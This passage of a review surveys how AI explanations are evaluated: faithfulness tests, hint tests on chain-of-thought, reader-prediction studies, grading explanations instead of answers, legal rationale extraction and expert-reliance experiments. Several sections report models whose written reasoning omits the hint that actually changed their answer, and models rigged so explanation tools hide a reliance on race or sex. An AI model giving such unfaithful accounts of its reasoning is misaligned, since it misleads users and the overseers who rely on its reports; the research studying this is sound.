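Overlap with human markings can be a poor measure even of plausibility. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied ten systems that answer questions and select supporting sentences. The systems' scores for matching the reference answers and sentences correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations.

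### Testing explanations on real cases

Rawal and colleagues developed a method called AXE to avoid both unnatural inputs and the need for a known cause. It checks whether the features identified as important in an explanation can predict the model's output. For a given patient, AXE finds the patients in the data who are most similar on the explanation's highest-ranked features alone. If the model's outputs for most of these patients match its output for the original patient, the explanation gets a high score.

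In one demonstration, four common explanation methods gave four different accounts of a neural network's diabetes prediction for one patient. SHAP, which averages the effect of including or leaving out each feature, indicated that the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's response as the input changes from a neutral starting point to its actual values, indicated that it counted in favour. The two accounts cannot both be right in any ordinary sense, although part of the conflict may arise because the methods compare the patient with different starting points.

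With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0 on AXE, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. (LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for artificial variations of the case.) A difference of 0.2 corresponds to a single neighbour, so these scores illustrate how AXE works but are a poor basis for choosing between the methods.

A larger experiment used models that decided almost entirely by race or sex but had been rigged to make LIME or SHAP report a harmless feature instead. Rawal and colleagues wrote some explanations that named the true feature and others that named the harmless one, then checked which kind each test rated higher. AXE rated the true explanations higher in all ten set-ups. Two tests that change the input artificially did so in seven and three set-ups respectively, so together they were right half the time, little better than guessing. These tests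 vary the input in much the same way as LIME and SHAP, so a model rigged to make those methods give false explanations can also make the tests give wrong results.

This was a favourable setting for AXE, since a single feature determined nearly every output. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the output, which a feature can do without the model using it. For example, a model might decide by race in a place where postcode closely tracks race. An explanation that names postcode could then score well, although changing the postcode would never change the output. A test that alters the input would catch this mistake. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of test and investigate when they disagree.

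Tests of faithfulness disagree with one another. Rawal and colleagues included a method that assigns importance at random, which any sound test should rank last. The two tests that change the input artificially ranked it particularly well. Scores that compare explanations with a simple model's known weights also differed considerably. A developer who reports that an explanation method is "faithful" should therefore name the test, because another reasonable test might have favoured a different method.

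### Do written reasons mention what changed the answer?

A language model's description of its own reasoning may be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process in the model estimated the sum using something like a memorised table. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

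Tracing a model's internal processes takes a lot of work, so most researchers use hint tests. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue is probably part of the reason, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, 2025), which tested six kinds of hint on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Young (2026) summarises the findings in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail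 are not signs of faithfulness. Training the models to reach correct answers made them acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Rates also varied greatly with the kind of hint.

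| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the model switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

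The lowest figure may partly reflect chance. Young ran each question once without a hint, and a model can change its answer for other reasons when the prompt changes. The models answered 5,976 questions with the hint about an earlier answer. If they would have moved to the same wrong option anyway on 2 per cent of these questions, that would account for about 120 of the 650 switches. In those cases the hint would have had no influence, and leaving it out of the reasoning would be accurate. Repeating each question several times without the hint would show how often this happens.

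DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated and that the new standard for an acknowledgement was broader. The choice of grader alone can also change the results considerably. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for keywords and accepted any match, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For the hint that cited a professor's opinion, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. It also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. A response can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer, so Claude's stricter standard seems better. However, nobody checked either procedure against human labels.

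People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found some acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an evaluation of the hidden reasoning doesn't show that the explanation given to users is faithful.

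### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. No short text can describe everything that happens in a neural network, so leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false. They repeated the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80 per cent of the cases counted as unfaithful. They then applied different tests to the same cases.

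One test replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the model then changed its answer, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. By this standard, over 20 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful cases were faithful in many settings, and 60 per cent were in one. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the cases the test could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

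Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent for one model but below 50 per cent for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata or visual marks. Even for the model that came close to 90 per cent, a single explanation may be much less likely to mention the hint. If each attempt has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 per cent.

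The disagreement is partly about what people want from an explanation. Reasoning can influence the answer and still leave out the factor that decided it. If a system changes its diagnosis because a note in the file named a different disease, an explanation that discusses only the symptoms misleads the doctor who asks why, even if every step contributed to the new diagnosis. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a hint test alone cannot show that reasoning is worthless, but their alternative tests don't establish that it reveals what the reader needs to know.

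Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into several requirements. The model's conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and the explanation must include every critical cause. They also require the reasoning to be sound, which is odd, since a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include its flaws. For this reason, they acknowledge that soundness isn't strictly necessary, but they later list it among the necessary properties.

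Some failures are visible in the text. For example, a model may calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 and then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The reader can tell that the 13 came from something the model didn't write down. Finding other failures, like the one in the addition example, requires looking inside the model.

Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning without such checks. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. An estimated 217 of them treated the reasoning as an account of how the model worked and based a central claim on it, as did an estimated 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

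### Can a reader predict what the model will do next?

Counterfactual simulatability is a more practical test because it needs no access to the model's internal workings and no misleading hint. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure in which a reader sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. If the explanation attributes a heart disease diagnosis to the patient's age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. The test does not measure whether explanations help people make better decisions.

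The most favourable results for written explanations come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For each question they chose a similar one from the same dataset, usually a real case that differed in at most two features. Five other models acted as readers and predicted the answer to the second question, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

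normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, or 30 per cent. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and the normalised gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were consistently better, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons that other models lack. But the advantage was small. Even for the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's. Across the five families, another model's explanation provided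 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the task that any capable model could write, rather than from self-knowledge.

Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car had to continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue again. Gains were lowest on these dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest on diabetes, at 43 per cent, so a good average on medical data does not guarantee good results on ethical questions.

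Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less useful because stronger models are less easily misled by hints. That may be true of the leading models, but the open models in Young's study still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 per cent of cases on average.

Results on less structured tasks are worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examines unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five readers, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to give better explanations. The new explanations helped the weaker readers but hurt the stronger ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. It is probably much easier for an explanation to help predict a yes or no from a short list of patient features than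 odd behaviour in a long conversation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and models as readers, and Mayne and colleagues count its results as positive.

A model can also predict its own behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this by having models edit an input to change their own decision, then running the edited input to see whether the decision changed. Larger models succeeded more often. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits became smaller and closer to what people considered important, but the edits changed the decision less often, so a developer judging them by appearance would have chosen the worse prompt.

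Developers may want to train models directly on one of these measures. Sun tried this with chain-of-thought reasoning, using some measures that change the written reasoning and others that change the model's internal parameters. The two kinds were related, but training that improved one did not reliably improve the other. A model trained to pass a hint test should therefore also be given a test that was not used in its training, such as one based on predicting its answers to new questions.

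## Using explanation quality to measure the system itself

An explanation that helps a reader predict a model's next answer might also help an evaluator judge whether the answer is good. In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a system entirely on its explanations, so that nobody has to know the correct answers.

### The proposal

Groth and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no answer key, or one that soon goes out of date. A test built from old court appeals becomes unreliable when the law changes. Predictions about a new drug can't be checked until its trials end, and the most interesting questions in science are ones nobody has answered yet. Groth and colleagues add that test cases can leak into training data and may differ from the cases a system handles in use. They compare their approach to the way people review research, legal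 cases and medical decisions, judging the evidence and reasoning as well as the conclusion.

Under their definition, a system's performance on a set of tasks "is the aggregation of the quality of the explanations". The evaluation has three phases. During design and development, the evaluator chooses which qualities of an explanation matter. During deployment, the system or a separate program produces an explanation for each output. During evaluation, people or automated judges grade the explanations. Since every new output comes with an explanation, grading can continue as long as the system is in use.

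The qualities come from research on what makes an argument good. Groth and colleagues list 21, divided into logical and rhetorical. The logical ones include validity (the conclusion follows from the premises), soundness (the premises are true or plausible) and consistency (the argument doesn't contradict itself). The rhetorical ones include clarity, accessibility to the intended reader and persuasiveness. The evaluator picks the qualities that suit the field. In law, for example, Groth and colleagues consider persuasiveness and conciseness less important than validity, soundness and fairness.

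Grading explanations still requires ground truth, but about the premises rather than the conclusion. A grader can often check validity from the text alone, but has to know the relevant facts to judge whether the premises are true. This could be real progress. Nobody knows whether an untested drug will work, but a pharmacologist can check whether an explanation describes the earlier studies of it correctly.

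### A demonstration with one clinical trial

Groth and colleagues tried the method on a single trial, which compared INM-176, a herbal extract, with the standard drug donepezil in patients with Alzheimer-type dementia. They asked language models to explain why INM-176 is more effective. One set of explanations was supposed to be sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive, and the other the reverse. Other language models, with no human graders, then graded each set from 1 to 5, once without a role and once in the role of a lay reader. The last column shows averages calculated from these grades.

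| Explanations and grader | Soundness | Coherence | Clarity | Persuasiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but unclear: GPT-4o mini | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Sound but unclear: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Sound but unclear: GPT-4o mini as lay reader | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Sound but unclear: Gemini 2.0 Flash as lay reader | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Unsound but clear: GPT-4o mini | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
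| Unsound but clear: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Unsound but clear: GPT-4o mini as lay reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Unsound but clear: Claude 3.5 Haiku as lay reader | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.00 |

Groth and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the intended qualities in almost all cases, but graders given no role did so only for soundness and coherence. They gave both sets a 3 for clarity and found the supposedly unpersuasive set more persuasive. Perhaps a grader who notices that an argument is unsound will not call it persuasive, which would make the qualities hard to grade separately.

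In the role of a lay reader, Claude gave the set of deliberately unsound explanations a 3 for soundness and a 5 for clarity, and cited its lack of medical knowledge as the reason for its high grades. Its average of 4.00 is the highest in the table. If performance were a plain average, a system with unsound explanations could therefore score higher than one with sound explanations, depending on who graded them. GPT-4o mini didn't change any of its grades for this set when it took the same role, so the result may be specific to Claude. But the intended readers include patients deciding whether to join a trial, many of whom also lack medical knowledge.

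The demonstration has only 32 grades and does not test the central claim. No system predicted the trial's outcome, and nobody could have checked such a prediction against published results. *Angelica gigas Nakai (Korean Dang-gui) Root Alcoholic Extracts in Health Promotion*, a 2025 review, reports that the results had not appeared. The graders still gave the first set 3 or 4 for soundness, so they were grading how plausible the case for INM-176 seemed. Groth and colleagues call the example anecdotal and leave checking whether such grades match what the people affected regard as quality to future work.

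### How much a good explanation can tell

The proposal depends on how often wrong outputs come with good explanations. Suppose 80 per cent of a system's outputs are correct, and good explanations accompany 90 per cent of the correct outputs and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, 72 are correct with a good explanation and 12 are wrong with a good explanation. The chance that an output with a good explanation is correct is then

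72 / (72 + 12) = 0.86

which is not much better than the 80 per cent the evaluator started with. If good explanations accompany only 10 per cent of the wrong outputs, the chance rises to 72 / (72 + 2) = 0.97.

A poor explanation can be more informative than a good one, which is only weak evidence that an output is correct. In the first case, 8 correct and 8 wrong outputs have poor explanations, so an output with a poor explanation has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 80 per cent for all outputs. An evaluator could therefore ask an expert to check the outputs with poor explanations first.

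An output with a good explanation is also less likely to be correct when the task is hard. If only 30 per cent of outputs are correct and the other rates are the same as in the first case, an output with a good explanation has only a 39 per cent chance of being correct.

The proposal works less well when the evaluator scores whole systems. The system in the first case has good explanations for 84 per cent of its outputs, and the system in the second for only 74 per cent. The first therefore gets the higher score, even though both are equally accurate and the second is safer because its poor explanations usually reveal its errors. A third system that is correct only 60 per cent of the time would also score 84 per cent if it wrote good explanations for 90 per cent of its correct outputs and 75 per cent of its wrong ones.

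An evaluator who knows these rates can correct for them. If *g* is the share of all outputs with good explanations, *c* the share among correct outputs and *w* the share among wrong ones, then

accuracy = (g − w) / (c − w)

For the first system this gives (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.80, which is its true accuracy. But measuring *c* and *w* requires a sample of outputs whose correctness is known, and the rates may not carry over to another system. With the first system's rates, the third would appear to be 80 per cent accurate instead of 60. Explanation quality therefore can't replace a labelled sample, though it might help an evaluator learn more from a small one.

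Two of the tasks that motivate the proposal would allow such a check, because courts eventually decide appeals and most trials eventually produce results. Experts could grade the explanations before the outcome is known, and an evaluator could later compare the grades of explanations for correct and incorrect predictions.

### Coherent explanations of wrong answers

A large experiment with economics problems shows how good the explanations of wrong answers can look. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a verified answer and a worked solution. A second version of each problem added a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Each model answered each version five times with a request for a complete explanation and five times without one, which produced 45,402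 scored responses.

Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses with the worked solution in front of it. A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with it about the final answer in 97.6 per cent of a sample. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

| Share of responses | Original problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
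| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown (coherence) | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Response contains an explanation | 0.932 | 0.924 |

The irrelevant passage cut accuracy by 13 percentage points but coherence by only about 1. Most of the additional wrong answers evidently came with explanations that led coherently to them.

The table also limits how well coherence can predict correctness. Even if every correct answer to the original problems had a coherent explanation, at least 0.859 − 0.622 = 0.237 of all responses had a coherent explanation and a wrong answer. That is 63 per cent of the wrong answers. With the irrelevant passage added, at least 70 per cent of the wrong answers had coherent explanations. Knowing that an explanation is coherent therefore raises the chance that the answer is correct from 62 per cent to at most 72 per cent on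 the original problems, and from 49 to at most 58 per cent on the altered ones.

Groth and colleagues could reply that coherence in this sense is close to validity, and that they would also grade soundness. The share of responses with correct reasoning did fall with accuracy. But Grok could recognise correct reasoning because it had the worked solution, which an evaluator without ground truth would not have. A good economist might notice without a solution that a model had built its argument on an irrelevant passage, but the experiment did not test this. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against checking an argument's form than against expert grading.

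In a separate prompt, Akimitsu asked the models to rate how hard each problem was. The irrelevant passage lowered their scores by 17.6 percentage points on the quarter of problems they rated easiest and by 6.1 on those they rated hardest, partly because they already failed many of the hardest ones without it. An expert who checked only the problems a model rated as hard would therefore miss many of the errors the passage caused.

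Asking for an explanation also made the models more accurate, by about 6 percentage points. An evaluation that asks for explanations may therefore overestimate how well the same model does when users ask only for an answer.

Good explanations of errors are also poor evidence of good judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines 603 sessions in which six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing and explained themselves after learning the correct answer. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

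### Where better explanations went with better answers

Some studies have found the link the proposal needs between good explanations and correct answers. In the engineering study described earlier, sound reasoning and correct final answers nearly always went together. An older study, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), distinguishes whether an explanation is factual, meaning that the source text supports it, from whether it is consistent with the model's answer. Factual explanations accompanied correct answers much more often than nonfactual ones did. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on questions that require combining several facts, guessing that an answer was correct whenever its explanation was factual was right 80 per cent of the time. Consistency was a weaker sign of a correct answer.

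This is encouraging because a grader can compare an explanation with a source text without knowing the answer. It also fits the economics results, where an answer could follow from its explanation and still be wrong. Evaluators should probably spend more effort checking an explanation's facts than grading its structure.

*TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of written reasoning by looking for the elements of an argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described, such as a claim, the evidence for it and the principle that connects them. The scores had a correlation of about 0.75 with accuracy, and above 0.78 within each of seven models. Length and fluency predicted accuracy much less reliably. However, these correlations are between average scores and accuracy on whole benchmarks. Models may write better-structured arguments on easier benchmarks, so the result does not show that the scores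 can be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the same benchmark.

Scores for different qualities may also measure nearly the same thing. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to grade reasoning for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factuality. The first three correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61. A plain average of the four therefore counts almost the same quality three times and gives factuality, perhaps the most informative of them, a quarter of the weight. The grader also saw the correct answer, so the results can't show that the method would work without one.

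Other evidence covers only part of the question. For *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), a doctoral student who was not a biomedical specialist checked 100 explanations for a model's correct answers and found 99 consistent with the source, the question and the answer. Nobody checked the explanations for wrong answers. If those were consistent just as often, consistency could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that two strong models produced up to 98 per cent high-quality explanations and a smaller one 80 to 86 per cent. This fits the idea that better systems explain better, but the comparison covers only three models.

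In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) measured their system's accuracy and had legal experts grade its explanations. The system predicts whether Indian courts granted or dismissed an appeal, and it can run on different language models. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations per model from 1 to 5 on clarity, usefulness, and how well they linked the facts to the outcome.

| Model | Accuracy on 3,044 appeals | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
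|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

The most accurate model had the best explanations, but the least accurate had the second best. Ranking the four models by their explanations would have put Mistral ahead of Llama, which was 7.5 percentage points more accurate.

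Explanation quality tracked accuracy much more closely when Nair and Anish compared versions of one system. They removed each of four processing stages in turn and tested the result on 56 appeals with GPT-4o mini. Accuracy fell from 80.4 per cent to between 71.7 and 79.1 per cent, and the advocates' ratings of 15 explanations ranked the five versions in the same order as accuracy did. This is plausible because each stage supplied information for both the prediction and the explanation. But the advocates also had the case documents and the predicted outcome, so they could probably tell when a prediction was wrong and may have marked down its explanation because of it. A drop in explanation quality may still be a useful warning that a change has damaged a system, even if explanation quality ranks different models badly.

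### The human rights cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a study of the European Court of Human Rights, supports one premise of the proposal and undermines another. The court decides whether states have violated rights such as the right to a fair trial, and researchers train models to predict its decisions. Namazov, Koref and Habernal first checked the labels in two earlier datasets. In the 2019 dataset, only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly. The court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it never decided whether a violation had occurred. In some of the rest, the court had found a violation without using the keywords that the dataset's creators searched for. In the 2021 dataset, 1,005 of 1,045 labels were correct.

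Groth and colleagues are therefore right that ground truth can be badly wrong, but in this case Namazov and colleagues were able to repair it. They worked with a legal expert to write better filters and collected 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They used 1,573 of each kind and trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, to tell them apart. It reached an F1 of 0.77 overall, 0.76 on cases about the right to a fair trial and 0.83 on cases about private and family life.

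LEGAL-BERT gives a verdict without reasons, so the researchers used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract rationales from the text of each case. MaRC searches for short passages that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores words in several ways and keeps, for each case, the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. The researchers then ran the two deletion tests described earlier, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, on these rationales and, for comparison, on randomly chosen passages.

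| | Random passages | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

MaRC's faithfulness scores are strong, as Namazov and colleagues say, but ISR's, which they also call strong, include a sufficiency score barely better than chance. Both methods also had an advantage, because they choose passages by much the same effects that the tests measure. In another test, the researchers deleted an equal share of the text for every method and retrained the model, and ISR did better than MaRC, though neither came first.

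Legal experts were much less impressed. The main review covered ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. Expert A, who knew which right the state had violated in each case, read the facts and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then judged 30 sets of passages, ten each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR, without seeing the rest of the text. For each set, Expert B decided whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines for these decisions over twelve pilot cases.

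Expert B rejected nine of ISR's ten sets and seven of MaRC's ten on both counts. Many passages were scraps such as "stated that, based", irrelevant dates or strings of application numbers. Some ended just before the relevant words. Expert A had marked fewer but longer passages, often whole paragraphs that told the story in order. These totalled 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words) against MaRC's 5,183, so the problem with MaRC was not a lack of text.

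These are one expert's verdicts on ten cases, but an earlier training round with five other cases gave similar results. The experts judged each passage separately, and a majority found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

Automated judges could not replace Expert B. The researchers gave the same 30 sets to three openly available models, and the models agreed only weakly with Expert B, as measured by Cohen's kappa.

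| | Llama-3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the passages sufficient? | 0.40 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Do they support the outcome? | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.23 |

With only 30 sets, even the best figure is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.71). Adding examples of Expert B's verdicts to the prompt improved Gemma's results but worsened Llama's. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones might do better. A model could also reach the same verdict as Expert B for a different reason. In one case, Expert B rejected ISR's passages as random words, while Gemma's stated reason for rejecting them was that they described a property dispute and an eviction, a story apparently pieced together from fragments.

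### Is the model or the explanation method at fault?

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. The rejected passages alone cannot establish this, because the model's predictions may have been based on better reasons that the extraction methods missed.

The comparison between MaRC and ISR suggests that the methods are at least partly responsible. Both explained the same model's predictions, yet their sufficiency scores were 0.61 and 0.28. If performance were defined as the combined quality of the explanations, switching methods would change the system's performance without changing any predictions. The methods also cause the broken sentences, because they cut passages out of the text without regard for where sentences begin or end.

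The model may still have learned to rely on dates or paragraph numbers that happen to be more common in one kind of case. But dates can also be a legitimate reason, since a fair-trial complaint may concern how long the proceedings took. An excerpt that contains only a date doesn't show which explanation is right.

Two further tests would help to separate faults in the methods from faults in the model. Researchers could extend each passage to the full sentences around it and ask Expert B again. If the verdicts improved a lot, much of the problem would lie in how the methods cut the passages. Researchers could also change details that have no legal importance, such as paragraph numbers, and see whether the prediction changes. If it did, the model would be at fault, however convincing its rationales looked.

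*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) provides a cleaner example of a fault in the explanation. Models classified texts in several languages and identified the words behind each decision, with the explanation either in the language of the text or in English. The choice of language never changed a model's accuracy by more than 0.01. But when Qwen2.5-7B explained its decisions on Hindi texts in English, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461, meaning the words it named mattered less to its predictions. On Bengali texts, the same switch made the words it named overlap more with those people had marked (0.507, up from 0.375). An evaluator who scored the system on this overlap would have reported a clear improvement on Bengali, although its accuracy had barely changed.

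Conversely, an explanation can accurately report a decision that is wrong. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes an industrial monitoring system in which detectors decide what caused an incident and a separate language model explains the decision. The detectors were wrong in 26 of 260 incidents. In all 26, every explanation that passed the system's checks gave the wrong cause, because a rule required the explanation to state whatever the detectors had decided. The rule is sensible, since an explanation that corrected the decision would misrepresent it. But it means only a comparison with the real cause of each incident could have exposed the errors.

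## Measuring whether explanations help experts decide

An explanation can be faithful and well argued without improving anyone's decisions. Researchers test whether explanations help by having experts work on realistic cases with and without them, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. In these experiments, AI advice usually makes experts more accurate. Adding an explanation has produced much smaller and less consistent gains, and experts often follow wrong advice whether or not it comes with an explanation.

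### Alone, with advice, with an explanation

In the basic experiment, experts first decide alone, then with the AI system's output, and then with both the output and an explanation. The output has to be wrong in some cases, since otherwise experts could decide every case correctly by always accepting it.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ran this experiment with nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics. In each of three stages, the participants used 65 ultrasound images to estimate how far pregnancies had advanced. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days when they also had explanations, which showed the parts of an image that resembled parts of the model's training images. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would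 have done better by copying its estimates.

The last improvement, of 1.4 days, was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people can detect only large effects. The same people took part at every stage, but Nicolson and colleagues used a test meant for separate groups, which probably made a real change harder to detect. Results varied widely between participants. One participant agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing explanations and 98 per cent afterwards, while another went from 97 to 69 per cent. Some participants became less accurate, and neither age nor experience predicted which ones.

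Testing experts in a fixed order of stages can mislead, because they may improve with practice or by thinking about a case again. Randomly assigning experts to groups with and without explanations avoids this problem. A worse problem arises when a study leaves out the middle stage, in which experts see the model's predictions without explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would be under control. Their accuracy rose from 57 to 65 per cent when they received a model's predictions and explanations together, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

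Deliberately faulty explanations are a useful control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test in which clinicians were not told that the factors supposedly explaining an AI system's insulin doses had been shuffled. If shuffled explanations help as much as real ones, the benefit can't come from the information the real ones give about the case.

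### Why average accuracy can mislead

Experts rely on a system appropriately if they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Suppose the advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation changes the number of correct decisions as follows:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
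|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | 68 | 74 |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 8 |
| All cases | 80 | 82 |

Accuracy rises by 2 points, but errors on cases with wrong advice rise from 8 to 12. If the system is wrong in 40 of 100 cases at another hospital and experts react in the same way, they will be right 75 per cent of the time without the explanation and 71.5 per cent with it. Whether the explanation appears to help therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong, which researchers can control by choosing the cases.

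Accuracy can also rise just because people follow the advice more often. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 lay participants judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw the two separate assessments as well as the combined one. The combined assessment was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed, but participants followed it more often when they saw them agree. Seeing them disagree did not change participants' decisions. Written explanations also made participants follow the system more, whether or not it was right, and their accuracy improved because it was usually right.

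*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects using two rates that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed. The first is how often experts switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often experts kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100 per cent, but if experts always copied the AI, the first would be 100 per cent and the second 0.

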